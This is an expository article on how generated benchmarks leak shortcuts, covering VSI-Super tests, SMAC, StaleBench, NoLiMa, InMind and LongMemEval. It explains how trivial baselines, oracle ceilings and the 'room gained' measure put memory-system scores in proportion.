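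The result is weaker evidence of a position cue than it appears, because the network in the table may have made poor use of the passage. If so, dropping 19 sentences would barely lower its score, wherever the answer was. Another version of the network, which stored the words around each candidate instead of whole sentences, scored 29.1%, 32.4%, 55.7% and 56.9% on the same four word types with a useless passage and only the question to work from. For every word type, that is higher than both scores in the table. A stronger network, the Gated Attention Reader, got 74.9% on named entities with the passage and 50.6% with only the question, so the passage does help a model that can use it.

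A further control, giving the network one of the 20 sentences at random, would make the result easier to interpret. If the network did as well with a random sentence as with the last, the result would not depend on using the last one.

### Rooms that never come back

A generator can also leave a cue in how it orders a sequence. VSI-Super-Counting, a 2025 benchmark, joins clips of different rooms into a long video, and the task is to count the different objects of one kind, such as chairs. Because the video never returns to a room, a system can count the chairs in each room and add up the results without checking whether any of them appeared in an earlier room.

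Cambrian-S, a video model released with the benchmark, uses a counting method that fits this pattern:

1. It predicts the features of each frame and measures its error, which its builders call surprise.
2. A large error marks the start of a new segment.
3. It estimates the count for the segment that has just ended and clears its buffer.
4. It combines the segment counts into a total.

Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, tested this method by playing each ten-minute video several times in a row. Repetition adds no new objects, so the correct count stays the same. They call the test VSC-Repeat. (Their paper also introduces NoSense, a picture-matching baseline for a companion benchmark.)

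The score is mean relative accuracy, which gives partial credit for a close count and none for a count that is off by half or more. Cambrian-S scored 42.0% on the original videos, 3.6% on the 30-minute repeated versions and 0% on the one-hour versions. Its predicted counts grew almost in proportion to the number of repeats, which explains why the score fell to zero. If a video has 12 chairs and the model counts them again on each of three showings, it answers 36 and gets no credit.

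To check whether length alone explained these scores, Udandarao and colleagues compared them with Cambrian-S's scores on ordinary benchmark videos of the same lengths, where every room is new. Accuracy did not collapse on those videos, so the cause was the repetition rather than the length.

The Cambrian-S team replied in a letter printed at the end of the paper. They agreed that the failure is a limitation of their segmentation method. They had initially left repeated scenes out of the benchmark because repeats, though more realistic, make a strong general solution much harder to find. They said they would probably need to add repeats to the next version.

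That is a reasonable way to begin a difficult research problem, but it means a good score on the original benchmark isn't evidence that a system can recognise a room it has already seen. Replaying an entire clip is also an unusual kind of return. A video of someone walking through a flat and coming back to the kitchen would be a more natural test, and Udandarao and colleagues recommend long, continuous videos with revisits. They also suggest other changes that should not change the answer, such as altering the playback speed.

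### Agents that see only the time step

In a simulated game, the time step can be enough to choose the right action. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) tests how well AI agents cooperate in 14 battle scenarios. Each agent controls one unit, and the team fights the game's built-in opponent. Each scenario always has the same units and starting positions. If the game also responds the same way to the same actions, some fixed list of actions for each agent, one per time step, works as well as any strategy that looks at the battlefield.

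In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how close SMAC comes to this. They used two standard learning methods, MAPPO and QMIX, to train agents that received only their own identity number and the time step. The training algorithm could still see the full game state, but the agents could not see allies or enemies when they played.

These agents learned a good policy on ten of the 14 maps. The MAPPO version did as well as agents with normal observations on several of the easier maps, and on two harder maps it won often but clearly less than they did. Observation therefore helps on some SMAC maps, but an average win rate over all of them hides how much of the score an agent could earn by memorising a sequence.

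SMACv2, the repaired version, randomizes unit types and starting positions for each battle, so neither is known in advance. It also gives units their true sight and attack ranges. Agents that observed only the time step learned no good policy on any SMACv2 map, including maps where MAPPO and QMIX reached high win rates with normal observations. Those high win rates matter because if every method had failed, the failure of the time-step agents would not show that the repair had removed the shortcut.

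Ellis and colleagues also checked the repair by trying to predict trained QMIX agents' estimates of future reward, first from all the usual information and then from the time step alone. Hiding everything but the time step raised the prediction error by at most 7% of the average estimate on the SMAC maps they tested, and by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps.

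## Tasks where matching words or pictures finds the answer

A search engine, unlike a position rule, compares each statement's content with the question, but it ignores order, dates and most of the meaning. This is enough to find the evidence in many generated retrieval tests, because the generator produced the question and the evidence from the same record.

### How evidence comes to match the question

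Suppose a generator draws the record (Nadia Okoro, kayak, boathouse). One template turns it into the message "Nadia Okoro keeps the kayak in the boathouse" and another into the question "Where does Nadia Okoro keep the kayak?" Both contain her full name and the word "kayak", which few other messages contain. A real person would probably write something like "finally got it out of the garage, there was room at the boathouse" and ask months later where the boat is, so the message and the question would have fewer words in common.

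Planted evidence can also be easy to find because it differs from the text around it. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the builder hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text and asks about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims about whole novels, points out that the needle is easier to retrieve because it is unrelated to the surrounding text. A system that hadn't seen the question could find a sentence about a kayak in a tax manual by looking for the sentence least like its neighbours.

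Two standard search methods serve as baselines. BM25, the keyword formula, gives a text points for each question word it contains. A second occurrence of a word adds less than the first, and long texts get a discount. Rare words count for more, usually with the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of texts and n the number that contain the word. If 2 of 1,000 messages contain "kayak" and 950 contain "the", the weights are 6.0 and 0.05, so "kayak" practically decides the ranking by itself.

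Similarity search, also called dense retrieval, uses a trained encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers (a vector). It ranks texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the question's. It can match "boat" with "kayak" because the encoder has learned that such words occur in similar contexts. Encoders trained on pictures with captions can match pictures with phrases in the same way.

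If either method finds nearly all the evidence, finding it doesn't require a more sophisticated method. Some overlap is realistic because people often repeat their own words, but overlap that comes only from templates is unrealistic.

### Full names in StaleBench

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how much a memory test can depend on repeated names. The benchmark has 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The facts and their dates come from Wikidata, but a program writes the statements from templates and feeds them to the memory system in date order. The year is stored beside each statement, not in its text. Each question names its subject and asks for the current value, such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" The results here cover the 468 facts that Murshed kept for testing, which produce 995 statements.

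A blind rule ranks a correct statement first for 99.6% of the questions in this version. It extracts the subject's name from the question, finds every statement that contains the name, and returns the latest. It can ignore the rest of the question because the 468 facts have 467 different subjects, so a name nearly always identifies a single fact. With 6,083 unrelated statements added to the store, a blind rule still scores 97.0%.

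The blind rule answers eight more questions correctly than the benchmark's oracle, which scores 97.9%. The oracle starts with the correct grouping of statements by fact and keeps only the latest statement in each group. But it then finds its answer by similarity search, which sometimes returns a statement about someone else. Its score is therefore an upper bound only for systems that search in the same way.

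Murshed then made the names harder to match. The first statement about each fact still has the full name, but later ones use a short form where one is available, such as "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The questions keep the full name. In the table, the "overwrite" systems try to recognise when a new statement updates a stored fact, and then replace the old one.

| Method | Full names | Short names |
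| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.400 | 0.062 |
| BM25, then the newest of the top results | 0.936 | 0.726 |
| Similarity search | 0.464 | 0.111 |
| Similarity search, then the newest of the top results | 0.925 | 0.737 |
| Overwrite, exact name match | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Overwrite, approximate name match | 0.968 | 0.714 |
| Approximate match on statements and question | 0.989 | 0.831 |
| Overwrite, oracle | 0.979 | 0.827 |
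| Best released blind rule | 0.996 | 0.630 |

Exact matching looks as good as the oracle with full names, but its score drops from 0.972 to 0.169 with short names because it can't connect the later statements to the first. Testing only on full names would have suggested that recognising updates is a solved problem.

BM25 scores only 0.062 with short names, far below what picking a version at random would give. The first statement is the oldest and usually the only one with the full name, so searching for the full name now leads to the outdated value. The change removed one cue but created another, which a system could in principle learn to use by preferring statements about a subject that lack the full name.

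Murshed recommends the short-name version for ranking systems because the best blind rule there, a different one that matches names by their three-letter sequences, scores 0.630, well below the oracle's 0.827. But the table has a stronger trivial baseline, which runs a plain search and takes the newest of the top results. With the number of results tuned on separate facts, it scores 0.726 using BM25 and 0.737 using similarity search. This works because most of the short forms are pieces of the full name, so the search still finds them. A new system should have to beat 0.737, which is 0.09 below the oracle. It could also score higher than the oracle, as Murshed's best system does, reaching 0.912 by using a complete table of short forms on both statements and questions.

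Real nicknames are harder to match. For example, "VR46" shares no word with "Valentino Rossi". Murshed tested nicknames and other real short forms where they existed, and mechanical ones elsewhere. In that test, overwriting by approximate name match scored 0.573 and the oracle scored 0.726.

With full names, taking the newest similarity result scores 0.967 on the 423 facts with two versions but 0.533 on the 45 facts with three or more, a difference the averages hide. The tuned rule looks only at the top two results, so it often misses the newest version when there are more than two. Users most need a memory system to keep up with facts that change often, but these make up less than a tenth of the test.

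Murshed also ran existing memory systems on 150 of the facts, with Qwen2.5-14B writing the final answers. Using short names instead of full ones lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 50.0% for an older release of Mem0, from 83.3% to 60.0% for LangMem, and from 59.3% to 43.3% for Graphiti. Approximate name matching, which uses no language model until the final answer, fell from 100% to 92.0%. But Murshed gave it a considerable advantage by supplying a list of exactly the subjects the questions would ask about. On the full test set with short names, the method matched the oracle when the list had 468 names but fell 19.7 points below it when the list was expanded to 2,995.

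### The same first result and a different answer

Most of these scores measure only whether the right statement comes first. But a memory system usually passes several statements to a language model that writes the answer. Murshed therefore adds a measure called contamination@5, the share of questions for which the top five results include both a current and an outdated version of the fact. This measure has to be read alongside another score, because a system that returns only outdated statements scores zero.

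The clearest evidence for the measure comes from two systems that Murshed built to differ only in whether they keep or delete old versions of a statement. Both match the name in the question to a stored subject and put its newest statement first, and their first results are identical for all 468 questions. In the system that keeps old versions, these fill some of the other four places in the results.

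| | Keeps old versions | Deletes old versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right statement first | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Contamination@5 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B's answers, no dates | 0.327 | 0.983 |
| GLM-4.6's answers, no dates | 0.684 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2.5-14B's answers, with dates | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| GLM-4.6's answers, with dates | 0.957 | 0.972 |

Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B is 65.6 points less accurate when the old versions are present. Scoring only the first result can't detect this drop, and scoring whether the right statement is in the top five slightly favours the worse system.

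The size of the gap, however, depends as much on the prompt as on the memory. The statements in the prompt name two different teams and have no dates, so the text doesn't show which is current. Guessing between the two would be right half the time. Qwen2.5-14B does worse because it tends to answer from the last statement it reads, and these systems put the newest first. In a separate test with one current and one outdated statement, it scored 0.314 when the current one came first and 0.850 when it came last. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to the order but still did badly, scoring 0.592 and 0.637. Adding the year to each statement nearly closes the gap for both models. As Murshed acknowledges, this takes almost no effort where the dates are reliable, though some systems, including Mem0, don't return the date from which a fact holds.

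With full names, name matching plus recency is enough for the whole task, not just retrieval. The blind rule, which scores 0.996 on retrieval, could pass on only its first result. Qwen2.5-14B answers correctly 99.1% of the time when it sees only the current statement, so the rule would probably score about 0.99 on final answers too, level with the best systems. Murshed's argument that the 0.996 reflects a problem with the retrieval score rather than the task is therefore only partly convincing, even though final-answer accuracy ranges from 0.327 to 0.985 across systems.

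### An odd object in four frames

Pictures can leak in the same way. VSI-Super-Recall is the companion to the room-counting benchmark that Cambrian-S failed once its videos repeated. To build it, as described in *Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), annotators used an image editor to insert an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a video tour of a home. They then joined that video to other room tours to make videos ten minutes to four hours long. The model must choose, from four options, the order in which the object appeared in four places, for example on the bed, in the bathtub, by the sink and on the floor.

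Udandarao and colleagues wrote NoSense to see how little this requires. It uses SigLIP 2, an encoder for pictures and text, and no language model:

1. Turn the name of the object into a vector, combining several phrasings.
2. Take one frame per second and turn each into a vector separately, without reference to the frames around it.
3. Keep the four frames most similar to the object's name, in the order in which they appeared.
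4. Compare each of the four with phrases that combine the object and a place, such as a teddy bear and a bathtub.
5. For each answer option, combine the similarity of the first frame to the first place, the second frame to the second place, and so on. Choose the option with the highest score.

Chance is 25%. Cambrian-S appears here with the memory system that its builders designed for this task.

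| Method | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambrian-S | 45.0% | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| NoSense | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| NoSense, one phrasing | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| NoSense, whole question in place of the object's name | 90.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |

NoSense stays at about 95% on videos of two and four hours. Extracting the object's name from the question could be considered a form of help, so the last row gives the scores without that step. NoSense loses between 8 and 22 points but still scores far above Cambrian-S.

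Yang and colleagues had looked for shortcuts by testing an image model on the question alone, on a single frame, and on written captions of 32 frames. None of these tests could have revealed the problem. A single frame can't show an object in four places, and 32 frames from a ten-minute video are about 19 seconds apart, so they can easily include none of the edited ones. A baseline has to be simple, but its input also has to include the relevant evidence.

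### The reply from the Cambrian-S team

In a letter to Udandarao and colleagues, the Cambrian-S team accepts the NoSense experiments as sound but disputes the conclusion. The team compares VSI-Super-Recall to needle-in-a-haystack tests for text, which are useful for checking whether a language model attends to everything in a long text, even though a search tool can find the needle. The team wants to build a general model that can handle long memories, and a tool that only finds planted objects doesn't serve that purpose.

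The comparison is fair for low scores. NoSense shows that the evidence is visible in single frames, so when Cambrian-S gets 45%, it must be losing or misusing information it had. A low score is therefore informative, but a high score on a needle test shows only that the model found the needle, and Yang and colleagues claimed more than that. They wrote that their two benchmarks expose a need for true spatial reasoning, and that Cambrian-S's results on them are "compelling evidence" for models that predict what they will see next. If VSI-Super-Recall is a needle test, it can't support either claim. Cambrian-S also scores slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60-minute videos, 40.0% to 41.5%. Gemini falls behind on longer videos because they exceed its input limit.

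The team also argues that a model should not know the question while it watches, since people notice things without being told what they will have to recall. The team had thought of a solution like NoSense and assumed that this condition excluded it, though they concede that their paper didn't explain the condition clearly. The paper does say that Cambrian-S decides which frames to compress or drop without knowing the question, and searches its memory only once the question arrives. NoSense uses the object's name to choose frames as the video plays. The Cambrian-S team is therefore right that the two methods work under different constraints, although Udandarao and colleagues write that the constraints are the same.

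Hiding the question until the video ends doesn't rule out the shortcut unless the benchmark also limits memory. NoSense processes each frame separately, so it could store a vector for every frame, wait for the question, and then pick the same four frames. At one frame per second, a four-hour video has 14,400 frames. With roughly 1,150 two-byte numbers per vector, the vectors would take up about 33 megabytes, and those for a year of video about 73 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues want a memory that stays the same size however long the video is, so a strict limit on storage would make their argument much stronger.

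Cambrian-S's memory retains frames based on how badly the model predicted them. Its builders report that this error jumps when an unusual object suddenly appears, and the generator inserts exactly such objects into the videos. Part of the benefit of the surprise-based memory may therefore come from the editing, a problem the letter doesn't address. Asking about an ordinary sink that the camera passed four times would better test whether surprise is a good guide to what is worth remembering.

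### Needles that share no words with the question

The most direct way to deal with word overlap is to remove it. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) did this for needle-in-a-haystack tests in *NoLiMa* by writing needles that share almost no words with their questions. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while reading thousands of unrelated sentences.

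Modarressi and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model and one of the best they tested, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% on long ones. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models were down to half their short-text performance, according to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*. The short-text score is an important control because a model may fail on NoLiMa if it doesn't know where the opera house is. GPT-4o's 99.3% shows that it had nearly all the knowledge it needed, so its losses on long texts come from failing to find or connect the needle.

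These models are now old, and stronger ones may do much better, but small models still struggle. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's falls from 30.6% to 4.0%. On QA-1, a question-answering task in the same paper, their scores fall only from 86.4% to 77.0% and from 85.2% to 75.4%. The two tasks differ in more than word overlap, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Both models also do badly on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens, so some of their errors may come from difficulty with the association itself rather than the length of the context.

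A needle can still stand out after shared words are removed. For example, a sentence about where Yuki lives may look out of place in a passage from an unrelated book. The score also doesn't show whether a model found the needle or guessed the character. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) addresses guessing by requiring models to cite the needle as well as answer, in texts of up to a million characters. It also adds a second needle that states the missing link, and in one variant that link contradicts real-world facts. A model that relies on general knowledge instead of the text should fail that variant.

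### Facts that matter but don't look relevant

A memory system that relies on resemblance can make serious mistakes. For example, a user might mention a tree-nut allergy and later ask for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the two messages share no words and are not obviously about the same thing. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark of 125 such cases.

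Language models wrote 1,000 candidates from public sources such as food-safety guidance. The models were told not to name the personal fact, or an obvious synonym for it, in the later question. Li and colleagues then scored the candidates with BM25 and MiniLM, a small encoder, and still discarded 700 because the fact was an obvious match for its question. Further checks by a model and by human experts left 113, and experts wrote 12 more.

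Each fact goes into the middle of a long chat history, and 38 more sessions follow before any question. Li and colleagues then ask about the fact directly ("what am I allergic to?") and indirectly (the macaron recipe). For the indirect question, they measure whether the fact reached GPT-5-mini, which writes all the answers, and whether its answer took the fact into account.

| Method | Direct question | Fact reached the model | Answer took it into account |
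| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact placed in the prompt | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| Profile always in the prompt | 98.4% | – | 68.8% |
| Similarity search, large encoder | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Similarity search, MiniLM | 92.0% | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| BM25 | 53.6% | 3.2% | 9.6% |

Of the six memory systems Li and colleagues tested, MemoryOS has the best final score and A-Mem delivers the fact most often. Both almost always recall the fact when asked for it directly. The model can usually make the connection too, scoring 84.0% when given the fact. (This is easier than the full-history baselines on LoCoMo, where the model also has to find the fact.) Most of the loss therefore comes from the search step, which has to choose what is relevant before any model has seen the fact and the question together.

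The profile in the second row is a text file of at most 200 lines that GPT-5-mini rewrites after every session. The file goes into every prompt, so no search is needed, and its score of 68.8% supports that diagnosis. But having a profile isn't enough. MemoryOS also puts one in every prompt, and that profile seldom contained the needed fact.

Even the low scores in the last column overstate how much the memory systems help. Similarity search with MiniLM delivered the fact for one task out of 125, yet 12 of its answers got credit. In at least 11 of those, the model presumably mentioned the almonds without knowing about the allergy. The main results don't include a model with no memory, but this row suggests that it would score about 9%, so memory accounts for perhaps five points of MemoryOS's 14.4%. With only 125 tasks, a difference that small could be chance.

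This also suggests a trivial baseline for InMind, a model that ignores the user's history and attaches every common warning to every answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rewards relevant warnings but doesn't penalize unnecessary ones. Adding users who have no allergy and marking down answers that warn them anyway would fix this.

BM25 and MiniLM were bound to do badly, because Li and colleagues used them to choose the tasks. The large encoder's results are more informative, because it wasn't used in the filtering and still delivered the fact no more than 12.0% of the time in any system. Since the filter kept only pairs whose members don't resemble each other, the results measure how well search handles such questions, not how often users ask them.

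## Oracle baselines: upper limits, and rules that read what the generator wrote

Li and colleagues ran an oracle baseline when they put the user's allergy straight into GPT-5-mini's prompt. This gave the system information it would normally have to find, so they could see how well it managed the rest of the task. The resulting score is an oracle ceiling, which helps researchers see which part of a task is hard. An oracle-equivalent detector, by contrast, is part of the system under test. It recovers the field or label from which the generator computed the gold answer, so it can get a near-perfect score that is no evidence for the mechanism its builders propose.

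### LongMemEval with only the evidence

The best-known upper limit for memory systems comes from *LongMemEval* by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024). They wrote 500 questions with a language model's help and broke each answer into short statements of evidence. A model then wrote a chat session around each statement, in which the user mentions it in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. People edited these sessions, and a program then inserted them among unrelated ones.

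Because the builders know which sessions hold the evidence, they can also release a version that contains only those sessions. Qin and Lu counted an average of 1.9 sessions per question in that version and 47.7 in the standard one.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 87.0% of the questions correctly from the evidence alone and 60.6% from the full histories. Its score was 13 points short of perfect even with nothing to search for, and fell another 26 points when it had to find the evidence in about 115,000 tokens. Telling it to take notes before answering raised the two scores to 92.4% and 64.0%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same instruction raised the evidence-only score from 74.4% to 84.8% but lowered the full-history score from 33.4% to 28.6%. The upper limit therefore depends on the model and the prompt as well as the questions.

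Even with the unrelated sessions removed, a model still has to choose between the old and new statements of a fact that has changed, because both count as evidence. Qin and Lu tested this on the 78 questions about changed facts, using a small model that read the twelve messages most similar to each question. Of the questions they could score for this error, the model gave the outdated value for 23.6% in the full version and 19.6% in the evidence-only version, so removing 96% of the sessions made little difference.

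Newer systems score higher on the full histories than the 92.4% GPT-4o scored on the evidence alone. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports two runs of a system in which fixed code picks up to 16 sessions and Claude Opus reads them. It got 479 and 475 of the 500 questions right, or about 95%. Chanhnourack developed the system on these same questions and used slightly altered grading instructions, so the figures may be slightly too high. The 92.4% was an upper limit only for GPT-4o, so a system using another model can exceed it. On the same selected sessions, the number of correct answers ranged from 93 to 479, depending on the model that read them and its set-up.

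Confusing the two versions can make a memory system look better than it is. Chanhnourack found a public claim of 481 correct answers, which would beat 479, but the run log shows that the input was the evidence-only file, so the system had about two sessions to search instead of 48.

### The share of the room gained

A ceiling and a trivial baseline together put a gain in proportion:

room gained = (system − trivial baseline) / (ceiling − trivial baseline).

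A value of 0 means the system does no better than the trivial baseline, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. *Chain-of-Memory* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores for LongMemEval. Its system retrieves messages by similarity and links them into chains, choosing each new message for its fit with both the question and the chain so far. The baseline is plain similarity search over single messages, and Qwen3-32B writes all the answers.

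| Questions | Plain search | Chain-of-Memory | Evidence only | Room gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-hop (156) | 82.1 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 0.58 |
| Multi-hop (133) | 59.4 | 69.9 | 81.2 | 0.48 |
| Temporal (133) | 48.9 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 0.93 |
| Changed facts (78) | 74.4 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 0.44 |
| All (500) | 66.0 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 0.66 |

Despite the 0.93 for temporal questions, the system still gets many of them wrong, because Qwen3-32B misses three in ten even when given the evidence. Better retrieval can hardly help this model any further. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 91.0% of the same questions right when it reads the entire history.

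The result also depends on the choice of baseline and ceiling. Using Gemini's score of 89.2% on all 500 questions as the ceiling lowers the overall share from 0.66 to 0.45. If the baseline is instead Qwen3-32B reading the full history, which scores only 55.2%, the share rises to 0.80. The strongest trivial baseline is the fairest choice, since a weak one makes any system look good.

The share can exceed 1. When GPT-4o-mini writes the answers, plain search gets 124 of the 156 single-hop questions right, Chain-of-Memory gets 132, and the evidence-only version, which serves as the ceiling, gets 130. Chain-of-Memory therefore gains eight questions over plain search while the ceiling gains six, a share of 1.33. The two extra questions could easily be chance. When the baseline and the ceiling are this close, the share is too unstable to be of much use without the three scores used to calculate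 it.

The formula also works for error rates and for single parts of a system. Qin and Lu had a method for deleting outdated messages that helped on questions about changed facts but hurt on questions that asked for a count over many messages. On 62 questions about changed facts, the system gave 17 stale answers without deletion, 8 when an oracle identified the questions that needed deletion, and 11 when a model identified them from their wording. The model therefore achieved 6/9, or 0.67, of the oracle's reduction in stale answers.

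### Why a ceiling limits only systems of the same design

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026) rightly describes its oracle score as an upper bound for "any retrieval-only improvement". The bound applies to systems that use the same model, prompt and form of evidence, and differ only in how they find that evidence. Some questions can't have such a bound. The benchmark leaves its questions about people's traits out of the oracle score, because the evidence is spread through the whole dialogue and there is no particular passage to give the model.

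An oracle baseline's ceiling can depend heavily on the information the model is given. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory for agents that answer questions about building models, the agent got 83.2% of its answers right when its prompt contained the user's earlier messages. Adding the assistant's earlier answers lowered this to 44.1%. A memory system that stored only the user's messages could easily exceed the 44.1% "ceiling".

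A perfect component may also fail to help if the weakness is elsewhere. Qin and Lu built an oracle for FactConsolidation that parses every statement correctly and keeps only the latest value of each fact. With one lookup in this store, Qwen3-4B answered 31% to 39% of the multi-hop questions on the shortest list correctly, compared with 41% using P-Mem's own imperfect store. The small model had trouble connecting the facts. The last-write program, which connects them in code, gets 95%. StaleBench's oracle likewise lost to a blind rule because of its similarity search.

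### An oracle that sees the generator's graph

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) gives the oracle the graph each case file was written from, not just the relevant text. The benchmark has 24 case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. For each case, a program first builds a graph of events, evidence and conclusions, with links showing which depend on which. A language model then writes up the graph as a case file of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Ordinary systems get only the case file or passages from it.

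In Arya, the best ordinary system answers 22.4% of the questions correctly and the best oracle 54.6%. People who received a packet for each question, with the relevant part of the graph and matching passages from the case file, scored 63.0%.

| Task | Best ordinary model | Oracle | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolving conflicting accounts | 27.8% | 88.9% | 70% |
| Finding which conclusions fail | 18.2% | 81.8% | 45% |
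| Reconstructing a chain of evidence | 18.2% | 77.3% | 58% |
| Working out what would have happened | 23.5% | 41.2% | 37% |
| Combining constraints on time | 20.0% | 33.3% | 78% |
| Looking up facts about time | 35.3% | 23.5% | 90% |

Arya attributes the gaps of about 60 points in the first three rows mainly to retrieval. That seems doubtful, because the ordinary models in this comparison had the whole case file in their prompts. The oracle's prompt wasn't shorter either, since GPT-5.1 used about 79,000 tokens per question as the oracle and 65,000 when it read the case file.

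The graph's explicit links are a more likely explanation. In one case, a detective smudges the fingerprints on a coffee mug, so the fingerprint match fails, but the discovery of cyanide in the mug remains valid. The generator finds the gold answer by removing the damaged evidence and following the links to see which conclusions have lost their support. The oracle can follow the same links, while other systems have to infer them from prose. Arya's results for retrieval systems also support this explanation. Even when the retrieved text included all the evidence for a question, these systems answered correctly only 20.6% of the time.

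In the last row, the oracle does worse than an ordinary model, perhaps because the graph omits details that the prose makes plain. The percentages for both are consistent with only 15 to 22 questions per task, so the gap could be just two questions. But the oracle also scores lower in the main results, which give partial credit (0.348 against 0.490).

People had no such trouble with facts about time, but they scored far below the oracle at working out which conclusions fail, so neither score is an upper limit for the other. The human figures are also rough, because they come from 60 questions and have a standard error of about six points. Majority votes on ten questions per task can't produce scores of 78% or 37%.

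### No memory and full information in games

Reinforcement learning researchers use the same pair of limits. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call a task "memory-improvable" if an agent with more information about the state of the game does better than one with less, when other factors are roughly equal. If both do equally well, a high score on the task can't show that an agent has a good memory.

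Their example is Battleship, where the agent fires at squares on a grid until it has hit every ship. There are three versions of what it sees:

1. The result of the last shot only. An agent without memory forgets where it has already fired, and its score is the floor.
2. A grid of all earlier hits and misses. This is what a perfect memory would contain.
3. The grid with the ships' positions added. The agent never needs to miss.

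A perfect memory can't reveal ships that the agent hasn't found, so the agent usually can't match the third version. Using it as the ceiling would make a good memory look poor. For the full-sized game, Tao and colleagues calculated the ceiling from a program that makes the best use of its past shots.

They tested three learning methods with memory on a suite of such tasks, from mazes to simulated robots, and ran each 30 times. All three did better than the agent without memory and worse than the one with more information. This fits the idea that remembering produced the gains, though an agent could score between the two limits for other reasons.

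Some older tasks failed the check because the supposed ceiling was too low. In one set, the agent controls a simulated robot but sees only the positions of its joints, or only their speeds. On two position-only tasks, an agent with a recurrent network and partial information beat an agent with no memory and full information, probably because the recurrent network was easier to train or better suited to the task. The comparison would be fairer if both agents had the same kind of network. Tao and colleagues did something close to this in Crafter, a survival game, where the ceiling was a transformer agent that could see its inventory and the other agents couldn't see theirs.

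### The V142 tables

Pan had many high scores on V142, the last of the synthetic benchmarks behind ConvMemory, but it was hard to tell what produced them. The proposed system, "bitemporal", combines a learned component that finds statements relevant to the question (its "support") with a hand-written rule for ordering them. If the question contains a date, the rule uses it as a filter. Otherwise it ranks statements by event time alone.

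Pan compares this with the learned component alone and with two simpler orderings, which presumably use the same component. The table gives the share of questions for which the first result was right and the share for which it was stale. For dated questions, "stale" seems to cover any version that is wrong for the date asked.

| Ranking | No date: right | No date: stale | Dated: right | Dated: stale |
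| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support only | 0.466 | 0.399 | 0.6675 | 0.3325 |
| Write order | 0.709 | 0.129 | 0.3025 | 0.6975 |
| Event time | 0.736 | 0.070 | 0.1450 | 0.8550 |
| Bitemporal | 0.736 | 0.070 | 0.9475 | 0.0525 |

On questions without a date, the bitemporal system gains 0.736 − 0.466 = 0.270 over support alone. Ranking by write order gains 0.709 − 0.466 = 0.243, or 90% of that. Using event dates adds the other 0.027. The filter never runs on these questions, so the last two rows are identical.

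On dated questions the gain is almost the same size, 0.9475 − 0.6675 = 0.280, but here it depends entirely on the filter, which reads the date in the question just as the date-reading rule does in the home-city test. Ranking by write order or event time does worse than using no ordering rule, since the newest statement is usually wrong for an earlier date. Pan wrote the filter's rule by hand, so the result can't show that the system learned to reason about time.

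Suppose a paper pooled the two sets, with a share w of dated questions. The average gain would be

0.270(1 − w) + 0.280w,

which is between 0.27 and 0.28 whatever the mix. Pan warns against reporting a single "bitemporal +0.27" for this reason. The arithmetic would be fine, and the steady figure might even look like evidence of one robust mechanism. But on undated questions most of the gain comes from the order of storage, and on dated ones it comes from a filter that Pan wrote.

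The room-gained formula makes the choice of baseline explicit. With a ceiling of 1, the bitemporal system gains 0.270/0.534 = 0.51 of the room on undated questions when the baseline is support alone, and 0.027/0.291 = 0.09 when it is write order. On dated questions, write order is a poor baseline and inflates the share to 0.92. The appropriate baseline there is the date-reading rule with the same learned component. That baseline is the system itself, so the share is zero.

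Some of the remaining errors also have causes other than time. On undated questions, the bitemporal system's first result is right for 73.6%, stale for 7.0%, and wrong in some other way for 19.4%. Even if better handling of time corrected every stale result, the score would only reach 80.6%.

### Signs of an oracle-equivalent detector

A rule may be reading what the generator wrote if its detector learned from the generator's labels. Suppose a generator marks each statement as an "update" or a "mention" and takes the newest update as the gold answer. A classifier trained on those marks learns which phrases the templates use for updates. A memory system built on that classifier will then find nearly every gold answer, and its builders may credit the result to its elaborate handling of conflicting facts.

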